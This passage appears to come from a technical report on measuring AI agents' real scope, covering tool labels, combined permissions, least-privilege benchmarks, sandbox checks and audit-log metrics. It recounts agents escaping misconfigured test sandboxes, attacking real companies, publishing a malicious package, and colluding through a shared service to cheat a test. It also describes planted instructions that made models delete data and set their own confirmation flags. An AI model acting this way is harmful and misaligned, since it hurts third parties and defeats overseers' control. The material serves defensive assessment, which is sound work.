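An agent that needs approval for particular commands may be able to do the same thing another way without approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) traced how 41 open-source hosts and development kits handle tool calls. One of them, LobeHub, asks for approval before running blacklisted shell commands or accessing credential files, but not before making an ordinary delete call to a tool server that the user has added. A scorer who credits such an agent with "approval for dangerous commands" has accounted for only one of the several ways it can delete data.

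Code execution doesn't always give an agent a wide scope. An agent in a container with no credentials and no network connection can run any program but affect only the files inside the container. A rubric that gives its highest scope level to every agent that runs code will overstate this agent's scope.

### Labels written by the tool's supplier

A supplier's annotations can mark an MCP tool as read-only or destructive, and can also state whether repeating a call changes anything further and whether the tool reaches outside its local environment, according to a post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project. The supplier writes both the annotations and the code, and the protocol has no built-in way to compare them. The specification therefore tells hosts to distrust annotations unless they trust the server.

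*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no safety annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from 195 randomly drawn servers. Suppliers tended to annotate either every tool on a server (72 servers) or none (122 servers). The share of tools without annotations was lower, at 41.5%, in an earlier hand-picked sample because it contained many reference servers, whose developers do annotate their tools.

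A field can also have a value that means nothing. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) recorded the labels on 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry. The "destructive" field had a value on 65.8% of them, but it applies only to tools that aren't read-only, which left 12.9% with a usable classification. Only 3.1% declared a destructive operation. One publisher supplied a large part of the census, so these percentages partly reflect that publisher's habits. They also cover only what was declared, because Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools.

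#### Comparing labels with code

Yao and colleagues compared tools' labels with their code in 1,000 repositories sampled from the official registry. They counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server, and that another 20% have only the label. The margins are wide (43% to 88% for the first figure), but the combined 90% without a confirmation step has a narrower interval of 82% to 95%. Language models classified the tools. Two people checked 60 of the tools and mostly agreed, but they judged five of the supposedly destructive actions reversible or harmless, so the definition was probably too broad.

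A false label is worse than a missing one, which does limited damage if people follow the specification and treat unlabelled tools as destructive. Yao and colleagues considered the case where every host asks for approval before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. They calculated that the call would still go ahead unapproved in 5.4% of pairings of a host with a destructive tool, because the supplier had labelled the tool safe and the server didn't ask for approval either. That figure covers tools their scanner had flagged as possibly destructive. Including those it missed raises it to at least 10.6%.

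*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares tools' code with the descriptions that models read when they choose a tool. Its checker asks a language model whether the two are consistent, asks again whether they are inconsistent, and has it arbitrate if the answers conflict. The checker found mismatches in 1,907 (9.93%) of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 11.3% of tools had no description.

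The 9.93% figure overestimates hidden scope. The most common mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, was a tool that did less than described, so its declared scope was larger than its effective scope. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of cases, or about 2.5% of all the tools. Shi and colleagues constructed an example in which a tool described as searching local files by name also opens the search folder's permissions to everyone. The 2.5% is a minimum for hidden scope, because Shi and colleagues count functions missing from a description as a separate type of mismatch. Since 8.3% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, a company that checks its suppliers may be able to avoid many of them.

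A scorer can fairly safely accept a supplier's label that a tool is destructive, because the supplier has little reason to say that about a harmless tool. A read-only label lowers the risk score, so it is the one to check against the code.

#### Labels and confirmations as boundaries

Even an accurate label doesn't restrict an agent unless software acts on it. Yao and colleagues traced 41 hosts and development kits, and in 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change whether a call to it needed approval. By default, 32 had no approval step for ordinary tool calls, although many let developers add one.

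A server and its host can each rely on the other to ask the user before a destructive action. One database server asks the user to confirm before dropping a database, but proceeds if the host can't relay the question. A mapping server's developers turned off its confirmation by default, reasoning that hosts already guard destructive calls. If such a server runs under a host with no approval step, the user isn't asked, although the documentation for each may suggest otherwise.

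Yao and colleagues tested the consequences with a harmless server that stored notes. The user asked the agent to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. Four of five low-cost models deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. Where the server had only a destructive label, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. Another version required the call to include a confirmation flag, but the models could set that flag themselves. They did so successfully in 127 of 169 attempts even when the planted text didn't mention it. A tool list that includes "requires confirmation" therefore has to specify whether the user or the model confirms.

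### Permissions that combine

Permissions that look modest one at a time can be dangerous together. In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example, a stranger can get an agent to publish a user's private code if the agent can read issues posted by strangers, read private code, and propose changes to a public repository. Removing any one of these permissions prevents the leak.

An agent can combine permissions that it never holds at the same time. If it reads private code, loses that permission and then gains the right to write publicly, the code is still in its working context, so it can publish the code. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count a permission as part of the combination until the session ends and its context is gone. A score based only on current permissions would miss this risk.

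#### Two agents that pass separately

Combinations across agents are harder to see, because each agent usually has its own entry in an inventory and its own score. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find them. The method starts by arranging a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root and teams further down. The distance between actions on two different resources is

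d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the root as 0, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Two sensitive resources in different finance teams share the finance division at depth 2, so with F at 1.75 their distance is 1.75/32, or about 0.055. A finance resource and an engineering resource share only the operations unit at depth 1, so their distance is 1.75/8, or about 0.219. An agent's radius is the largest distance between any two of its actions, and the policy sets a maximum for it.

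The next step is to map which agents can influence others. One agent can influence another if the distance their actions span reaches a chosen threshold and it can either write to something the other reads or exchange messages with it. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents.

In one of Parisel's examples, the maximum radius is 0.5 and the influence threshold is about 0.219. A payments agent writes wire transfers and adds entries to a queue of signing authorisations. Both resources belong to finance, so its radius is 0.055. A release agent reads that queue and an engineering release manifest, and its radius is 0.219, so both agents pass. The payments agent still passes when the release agent's actions are added to its own, because its radius rises only to 0.219. But an entry in the authorisation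 queue unlocks the release manifest, so the payments agent can approve access that the release agent then uses. Parisel's method therefore flags the pair. Parisel calls such cases "collusion", though the agents need not intend anything.

Scoring each agent separately misses this because it depends on a relation between the two agents, in which one's approval lets the other do something it otherwise couldn't. Adding the two scores wouldn't reveal it either, since both are small.

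The repository agent could end up in a similar pair. Suppose the company moves its right to merge to a review agent, which reads proposals and test results but can't write code. Each agent now looks safer than the original. But the repository agent writes the text that the review agent relies on when deciding whether to release the repository agent's code. An attacker who plants an instruction in a bug report might get that instruction through both agents. Parisel calls this pattern "decision manipulation".

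The calculation takes little computing power. The number of comparisons grows at most with the square of the number of agents times the square of the number of actions each can take, so 100 agents with 50 actions apiece need about 25 million. Preparing the inputs is harder, because people have to supply the tree, the sensitivity ratings, the thresholds and the list of which approvals unlock what. The method is deliberately pessimistic, because it assigns each agent all the actions of any agent it can influence, whether or not that influence could produce them. In a company whose agents all share a message channel, it could assign nearly every agent the permissions of all the others if the threshold is low. The distance between actions depends only on where resources sit, so reading a file and deleting it are at distance zero. Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company, so it is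 unknown how many of its warnings would matter in practice. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and list limits on what permitted actions may add up to as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

### Whether models use the surplus

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models avoid using permissions they don't need. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management. Each area has 20 "skills", which are written instructions for a type of task, and between 56 and 62 tools. Li and colleagues sorted the skills and tools into five levels of privilege, from observing to bulk or administrative control, and deliberately made them overlap. To count unread messages, for instance, a model can choose a skill that only observes the mailbox or one that can manage all of it.

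The benchmark has two tests. In the first, with 600 requests, the model sees short descriptions of the skills and picks one. In the second, with 1,543 requests, it receives a suitable skill with its full instructions, including what the skill may not do, and picks tools from the complete list for that area. The model never sees the privilege levels. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 52.7% (GPT-5.4) for skills and from 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) to 66.6% (GPT-5.4) for tools. Both rates depended heavily on how the request was worded.

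| Test | Type of request | Failure rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Needed authority nearly explicit | 3.3–16.7% |
| Skills | Wording suggests a wider scope | 75.3–87.3% |
| Skills | Verb has several meanings | 33.3–61.9% |
| Skills | Phrasing suggests comprehensive control | 17.5–40.8% |
| Tools | Narrowest tools are obvious | 4.5–50.9% |
| Tools | Broader tool needs fewer parameters | 75.0–97.8% |
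| Tools | Request mentions several targets | 12.2–68.0% |
| Tools | Request is close to the skill's limit | 71.1–96.0% |

The repository agent faces a choice like the one in the convenience setting. Its writing tool needs a repository, a file and the new contents for every change, while one shell command can alter many files. If models are more likely to choose the tool that requires fewer details, the agent will tend to use the shell, which has the widest scope of its tools.

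These failure rates include cases in which the model took no action or gave an unreadable answer, as well as cases of excess privilege. On tools, GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate of the ten models, at 66.6%, but the lowest rate of excess privilege, at 43.8%. The remaining failures, 22.8% of cases, were ones in which it took no action. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate of excess privilege, at 61.2%.

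The test for tools is also strict, since any tool outside the reference answer counts as excess privilege, even one that only reads. In online shopping, no model matched the reference answer more than 2.2% of the time. The models may choose more tools than they need there, or the reference answers may leave out tools a sensible person might use. Two of the researchers checked 200 requests and agreed on 193 of the reference answers, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the whole result.

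The prompt for choosing skills didn't ask for the least privilege. Li and colleagues left this out on purpose to see what models do by default, so the results don't show how well a direct instruction would work. The tool test gives better evidence on this, because the model could see the skill's written limits and often went beyond them. This is evidence against relying on written limits to restrict an agent. However, the models only named the tools they would call, and no call took effect. In a deployed system, an access check might have refused some of the calls.

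FORTIS and the earlier study, in which more than half of the models often chose tools with more privileges than they needed, make it hard to assume that the scope an agent uses will stay close to its declared scope. FORTIS doesn't show that agents use everything they can reach, and an unnecessary tool call may do no harm.

### Computing effective scope

An agent's listed permissions fall short of its real ones partly because companies don't check what it can access. Many services publish their access rules in a form that software can read, so a company can calculate an agent's effective scope instead of asking about it in a questionnaire. For example, GitHub assigns each user one of five roles in a repository, from read to admin, and Amazon's cloud service classifies every action by type, such as reading, writing or managing permissions.

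OAuth, a widely used system for letting one application act on a person's account in another, divides access into named scopes, each of which allows certain operations. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) groups an agent's tool calls by scope, ranks scopes that allow more operations as more sensitive, and solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest set of permissions that covers the calls a task needs. Any permissions the agent holds beyond that set are surplus. Zhu and colleagues applied the method to ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and found six connectors in use with more permissions than they needed. When they asked language models to pick the smallest set instead, proprietary models got it right 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%.

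This is a good answer to the problem of broad tokens, and the repository agent's company could apply it in an afternoon. A short script could query the hosting service for the engineer's role in each repository, which would reveal the other 27. If the company then replaced the personal token with one limited to the three named repositories, the declared and effective lists for the hosting service would nearly match. Issuing new permissions for each task goes further, and belongs with the discussion of access decisions. For an agent with a narrow token, a few specific tools and no code execution, it would be wrong to call the declared scope a fiction.

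MiniScope's guarantees hold only for tools that do what their specifications state, and the studies of tool labels show that some don't. Its results are also no finer than the scopes, so it can't separate the message a user wants deleted from the rest of the mailbox if one scope covers both. Zhu and colleagues leave multi-agent systems to future work. Parisel's method does cover them, but it relies on approval relations that someone has to write by hand.

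The most demanding condition is that the calculation must include every credential the agent can use. Parkinson and colleagues call this "coverage soundness" and list what breaks it: credentials already inside tools, tokens that tool servers keep, and confused deputies that act on the agent's behalf. The repository agent's shell makes the condition hard to meet. If a developer once saved a database password in one of the thirty repositories, the agent can read the file and log in to the database. The hosting service's records would correctly list the agent's permission to read the repository, but not its access to the database.

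## When sandboxes and test environments do not contain the agent

Many scores give an agent credit for running in a container, on a restricted network or against a simulated target, because these should keep some of its actions from having outside effects. The code-inspection rubric, for example, gives its lowest environment level to agents with limited internet access, and Prediction Guard's formula includes a rating from 1 to 5 for network reach.

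Scorers usually learn about the boundaries of a sandbox or test environment from a configuration file or someone's description. Each boundary prevents a particular kind of effect and needs its own check.

| Boundary credited | What it should prevent | Check that would earn the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Changes to the machine it runs on | Try to alter a harmless file on that machine from inside |
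| Network rule | Contact with outside systems | Try to reach an outside server, directly and through every service the agent may use |
| Simulated target | Harm to real organisations | Look up every invented name and address on the public internet |
| Separate containers for separate agents | Agents passing each other information | Leave a marker from one container and look for it from another |

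The repository agent's container would probably pass the host check but fail the network check. A single credit for "sandboxed" would hide that difference.

In 2026, four leading AI developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems from test environments that should have been closed. Readers can use their reports to compare the boundaries people thought were in place with the actual ones.

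### The test environment with an open network

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, builds hacking exercises for several developers. Many are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents from Irregular's exercises. In each case, the prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected.

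| Model | Runs | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered one company's systems and reached a database of production data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public source of Python software, which 15 real systems installed |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

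A scorer working from the prompts would have put these environments at the rubric's lowest level and given them a 1 for network reach. The machines could reach the open internet, so the correct score was 5. The scorer could have found the error by trying once to contact an outside server from inside the environment. Correcting it would have raised the environments only to the rubric's middle level, which includes containers with internet access.

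Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), lists validating all internet access paths as one of the measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incident dates from January, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July.

The two companies also seem to have understood the boundary differently. Anthropic's first report blames a misunderstanding between them. An unnamed source quoted in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the access was unintentional, but that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. If one organisation describes a boundary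 and another builds it, a questionnaire completed only by the first is weak evidence that the boundary exists.

#### A fictional company with a real name

The simulated target was a separate weakness. Irregular had invented a company for one scenario without realising that its name matched a real internet domain. Its staff normally check for such overlaps, but they missed this one because the site was little known. The instructions gave the target's internal addresses, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site.

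A scorer would have treated the exercise's target as fictional and therefore apparently impossible to harm. Looking up the name on the public internet would have shown that it also belonged to a real target. The lookup has to be repeated, as Irregular now recommends, because someone can register a matching domain after the scenario is written.

Watching the agents would have been a poor substitute for these checks, because a connection test can find an opening even if no agent has used it. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a person who carefully watched 1,000 runs would have had at least a 90% chance of seeing no incident, even if the connection was open in every run.

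#### The same gap at OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI's models were also told in their instructions that they had no internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported, in a statement on third-party tests, that a model exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. A connection test and a name lookup would have helped here, as they would have in Anthropic's case.

Meta has disclosed less. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a model internet access and that the model exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the other company's internal systems. NPR (2026) attributes the incident to human error, not an escape, and reports Irregular's view that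 it was the same kind of incident as Anthropic's. A scorer would have rated the network as closed, but a connection test would have shown that it was open. Meta hasn't explained how the model came to attack that company, so it is unclear whether a name lookup would have helped.

In May 2026, a Gemini model at Google entered three companies' systems during an exercise. Sabin reports that the model should not have been able to get online and that the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real one. An assessor would therefore have given credit for a closed network and a simulated target. The connection test would have shown that the model could get online, and the name lookup would have found the real company. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real.

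Irregular says these four disclosures all concern the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single scenario, so they are not independent failures. It probably means the scenario with the shared name, because Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. Either way, the cases are weak evidence of how often test environments in general are open, but they show how far one unchecked setting can spread when several organisations rely on the same supplier.

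### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI's test environment poses a harder problem for scorers, because much of its isolation was real. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". Agents could install software packages only through an internal service that fetched them from public registries and kept copies, so the agents did not need to contact the outside world themselves. A scorer would reasonably have rated network reach at 1 or 2 and assessed each agent as working alone.

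In July 2026, agents in this environment gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on a hacking test. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the package service, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These numbers are approximate because some activity was missing from the data and the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

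Here, the scorer would have wrongly recorded a pass on the simple connection test, because an attempt to reach an outside server directly from a container would have failed. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that blocking direct access was not enough when agents could reach shared services that had routes out.

Finding the difference would have required two other checks. If someone had left a marker in the package service from one container and looked for it from another, they would probably have seen that the agents weren't isolated. Wijk and colleagues understand that the service wasn't designed to separate its users' activity, so this part of the gap did not depend on an unknown flaw.

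The route to the internet depended on a flaw in the service that no review of settings could have found. Testers might have found it by attacking the service themselves. Even without finding it, they could have traced which systems the service was able to contact and seen that the agents' isolation depended on the service having no flaw an agent could exploit. A score could have recorded that dependence as a weakness.

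#### Evidence before the attack

OpenAI also had evidence from the agents' behaviour. By 26 May, agents had used the package service to reach the internet, and an internal team had observed some disallowed access. On 5 July, staff responding to an outage found that the service had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI took that installation offline, blocked the vulnerable routes it had identified and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents began exploiting a different flaw in the service the next day.

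The agents' exercised scope had therefore exceeded their declared scope about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A score that accounted for the May events would have counted the network boundary as broken and given no credit for it. Blocking the known routes in July would not have been enough to restore that credit, because there might have been others. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

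### A test with deliberate internet access

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in the same month, everyone knew that the network was open. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI gives agents internet access and disables some safety filters to learn what an attacker could do with them. A scorer would have rated network reach at 5, and a connection test would have confirmed that rating.

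The agents still took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI's account of the test lists 19 events, two involving its own model. The instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and put several systems off limits, but they didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

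An accurate score would not have prevented these events, but it would have shown that the written instructions were the only barrier between the agents and outside systems, which is a good reason to watch such a test closely.

### What carries over to ordinary deployments

Most business agents work under very different conditions. These models were told to break into something, and their developers had turned off safeguards to measure what they could do. Some of the tasks were also impossible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent that can finish its work inside the sandbox has less reason to look for a way out.

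Safeguards can also make a large difference. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. Anthropic tested the action filter in Claude Code's automatic mode against three of its incidents. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like a normal exercise.

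Models sometimes try to cross sandbox boundaries even when no one has asked them to hack. Anthropic built simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and system operations that an agent couldn't complete without probing or breaking its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a crossing in 70% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0%. Because the scenarios were built to provoke such attempts, these rates don't indicate how often models make them in daily use. They do suggest that a company that changes the model in its sandbox could see many more or many fewer attempts.

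The misconfigured network applies most directly to business use, because it had nothing to do with hacking. A container with the wrong setting is just as open when its agent is repairing tests. A faulty script or an instruction planted in a bug report could use that opening even if the model is not trying to escape.

Some evidence suggests that sandbox misconfigurations are common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a review of recent internal tests found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. The review found no case in which a model broke through the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. Correctly configured sandboxes can therefore contain agents, at least for the models and tasks in that review.

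Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The attack on Hugging Face supports this for very capable models that work for a long time near a service with a route out. The Irregular incidents support it much less. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened in an environment that was isolated as intended, and Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like them. It would be a mistake to score every sandbox as if it were absent, particularly one that has recently passed a test.

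### Testing a boundary

The simplest test of a network boundary is to run a program in the agent's environment, under the agent's account, that tries to contact an outside server the organisation controls. The server's log is more reliable evidence of whether anything arrived than an error message inside the container. A connection that the agent needs should still work. If it also fails, the blocked connection is only weak evidence that the boundary works.

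A fixed sandbox test checks only the escape routes its writer thought of. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

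When the same model is used to test the sandbox, the tester is about as capable as the agent the sandbox has to hold. A failed escape is still limited evidence that the sandbox is secure. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a model that finds no way out in a half-hour test might find one in a real run. Anthropic recommends testing at length before an evaluation that will involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

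It also asks these organisations to confirm that each exercise has a solution, and to word boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. A false claim can lead a model to treat real systems as part of the simulation, as happened in several of these incidents. Changing the wording removes one possible cause of this mistake, but it doesn't make the network more secure.

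#### Keeping the result current

A test result applies only to the environment as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI warns that gaps can appear later through human error or several seemingly unrelated changes, and recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to attack the boundaries they rely on. Anthropic wants the configuration of hacking tests verified before every evaluation. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which leaves little time for manual checks and makes automation more attractive.

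The organisation can automate two kinds of check. A configuration check compares the current network rules, permitted services and container settings with an approved version. It takes little computing power, so it can run constantly, but it misses any route out of the environment that isn't visible in the settings. Connection attempts can find some of those routes, and the organisation can repeat them on a schedule and whenever the configuration check detects a change.

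### Recording "tested" separately from "declared"

A score could record the claim and the evidence in separate fields. Suppose the repository agent's company blocks outgoing connections from the container, except to the hosting service and an internal package service that the agent needs to update libraries. An assessor then tests three of the boundaries.

| Boundary | Declared | Latest test | Status |
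|---|---|---|---|
| The container protects its host | Yes | An attempt to alter a file on the host failed | Tested |
| The container cannot contact outside servers directly | Yes | No connection reached the company's outside server | Tested |
| The package service gives the agent no route out | Yes | None | Declared only |
| The agent can write to only three repositories | Yes | A harmless write to a fourth succeeded | Failed |

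Each entry would also need a date, the method and the configuration version, so that a later reader could tell whether the result still applied.

The network rating is uncertain because the package service hasn't been tested. A scorer might rate the agent's network reach 2 if the service works as declared, but the right rating could be 5 if it has a route out, as OpenAI's did. Reporting "2 declared, 5 if the package service fails" would be more honest than choosing one number or averaging them. It would also give the team a reason to test the service, since a good result could lower the 5 without reducing the agent's access.

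Even then, a rating of 1 would be wrong, because the agent could still publish private code through the hosting service, which is a permitted destination.

A "tested" entry should return to "declared only" when there is a new model, a changed network rule or another permitted service. If anyone sees an agent outside the boundary, as an OpenAI team did in May, the entry should change to "failed" until a new test passes.

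## How observability is turned into a score

The simplest observability scores depend on whether an agent has logs or a dashboard. More detailed scores measure how many of the agent's actions are logged and whether the entries contain enough information to answer an auditor's questions. These scores take much more work because someone has to decide in advance which actions matter and what a useful entry contains.

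### Ratings based on whether logs exist

Cihon and colleagues set the observability level in their code-inspection rubric by searching the source code for logging, display and reply functions. An application with a configured display gets the best rating, and one that uses caching, logging or tracing gets the middle one. Caching is weak evidence of observability because developers mostly use it to avoid paying for the same model call twice. Agreement between the raters was also fairly low for this attribute.

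The rubric's rating doesn't depend on what the logs contain. AutoGen's logging function records each agent's input and output whenever it runs, along with the time, the cost and some identifiers. A developer who replaced it with a log of only times and costs would get the same rating. AIVSS, the scoring system for vulnerabilities in agents, also reduces observability to a single factor, "Opacity".

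If the repository agent's company stopped recording each call's arguments, the agent would keep its middle rating, even though an engineer could no longer tell which files it had changed.

Some metrics with "observability" in their name describe the agent's behaviour, not the quality of its records. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, calculates how varied an agent's actions are:

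H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of actions of type a. An agent that only searches has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its actions equally among four types has an entropy of 2 bits. An engineer can use a sudden change in entropy to decide where to look, but Arigbabu treats these values as descriptions, not quality scores. They also depend on how actions are classified in the log. If the repository agent's log records every shell command as the same type of action, a month of very different commands will look repetitive.

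### A model of the run and its record

Nian and colleagues propose much finer metrics for whether people can tell from the records what an agent did. They call this auditability rather than observability, a term they reserve for tracing tools and dashboards.

Scoring starts with the verdict an auditor has to reach, written V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), which covers the action (s), its context (c), whether the action complied with a stated policy (ν), who or what was responsible (r), and how well the supporting record is protected (σ). A record can be good enough for one of these and useless for another, so each has its own metrics.

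The metrics compare what happened during a run with what the record preserves. A run is

X = (A, S, ψ, ρ)

A is the set of components involved, including agents, tools, services and people. S is the sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and context such as its approval status. The function ψ assigns each step to a phase of the work. The function ρ gives each step a chain of responsibility, from whatever carried it out back to whoever started the task.

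The record is

L = (R, σ)

R is the list of entries, and σ is whatever protects them from alteration, which may be nothing. Several entries can describe the same step, and the metrics combine everything they preserve about it. The repository agent's company could therefore use its own log together with the hosting service's change history, and might reconstruct an action that neither fully describes.

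### Coverage and fidelity

Let P be the set of steps that matter for policy, and C the steps in P about which the record preserves at least one field. The Action Coverage Rate is

ACR = |C| / |P|

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. The organisation decides which steps belong in P. Nian and colleagues suggest tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegation to other agents.

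Record Fidelity is the average share of the needed fields that the record preserves, calculated over the covered steps only:

RF = (1 / |C|) × Σ |N(s) ∩ F(s)| / |N(s)|, summed over every step s in C

N(s) is the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct the step's outside effect, and F(s) is the set of fields the record preserves about it.

Suppose the repository agent makes 20 tool calls during a task and the company counts each as a relevant action. All 20 appear in the log, so coverage is 20/20, or 1.0. The company decides that reconstructing a call requires five fields: the call with its arguments, whether it succeeded, what it returned, which files it changed and which outside systems it contacted. Each log entry has only the first two, so fidelity is 2/5, or 0.4.

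Another log might include only eight of the 20 calls but preserve all five fields for each, giving it a coverage of 0.4 and a fidelity of 1.0. Averaging the two metrics would give both logs 0.7, even though the first log is missing fields and the second is missing entries.

The coverage of 1.0 also depends on counting only tool calls as actions. If programs started by shell commands counted too, coverage would fall, but calculating by how much would require knowing how many programs ran.

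Fidelity can rise when a log gets worse. If ten of the 20 entries have all five fields and the other ten have only one, fidelity is 0.6. Deleting the ten incomplete entries raises fidelity to 1.0 and lowers coverage to 0.5, so a company that published only its fidelity would appear to have improved. Both metrics also give every relevant action the same weight. A log that misses one call in 20 has a coverage of 0.95 whether that call read a file or released new software.

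*Brain API* (2026) shows how a low-fidelity record of decisions about requests limits an auditor. It compares an ordinary admission log, which stores each proposal and whether the system accepted it, with a fuller record that also covers the available alternatives. Of six questions an auditor might ask, the admission log alone was enough to answer two on average, while the fuller record was enough to answer all six. The size of this gap isn't very informative, because the paper supplied both the questions and the system that produced the fuller record. But the cause of the log's failures is clear. It records that a request was admitted, but not which of several capabilities served it.

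*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a much fuller entry for a tool call. The entry would link the call to its session, to the agent's plan and to the token that permitted it. It would also record which policy version authorised the call and how many times the plan had changed since the user approved it. An investigator could then find every call that used a particular token after the plan changed. The entry is only an illustration, and a company that recorded this much for every file read might collect a lot of unnecessary data.

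### Phases of the work

Even a complete list of actions can leave out the context that makes them acceptable or suspicious. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent then changes the text and gets a person's approval for the second attempt. If the record shows only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did the job properly or worked around a refusal.

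To measure this, they divide a run into segments, each an unbroken series of steps in the same phase. The record covers a segment if an auditor can infer both that it happened and which phase it was. With I for the set of all segments and O for those the record covers,

LPC = |O| / |I|

GB = Σ length(i), summed over every segment i in I but not in O

A run can have a Lifecycle Phase Coverage (LPC) of 0.9 because the record lacks one segment of a single step or one segment of a thousand steps. Gap Burden (GB) distinguishes these cases.

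Suppose the repository agent's task has five segments: investigating the bug, editing the code, retrying after a failed test, waiting for an engineer's approval and opening the proposal. The engineer approves in a chat window that the log doesn't cover, so the log covers four of the five segments and LPC is 0.8. If the approval is one step and the engineer takes 16 hours to answer, Gap Burden is 1 when the company counts steps and 16 hours when it measures time. Nian and colleagues require each deployment to choose one unit and use it throughout.

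The true number of segments is hard to know because, if the record doesn't mention a retry, either there was no retry or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues think agents may need to record explicitly when they enter and leave each phase, and leave this as an open problem.

### Rules that a record can decide

Companies usually keep records to find out whether an agent followed the rules. Nian and colleagues consider only structural policies, which a program can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". Checking a policy π against a record L has three possible results: comply, violate or ⊥, which means that the record can't settle the question. The Structural Policy Decidability Rate is the share of the policies in a set Π that the record can settle:

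SPDR = |{π in Π : π(L) ≠ ⊥}| / |Π|

A high SPDR doesn't mean the agent behaved well, because a violation counts as decidable. An agent that broke every rule would score 1.0 if the record proved every violation. An agent with no rules would also score 1.0, because Nian and colleagues set SPDR to 1 when the policy set is empty.

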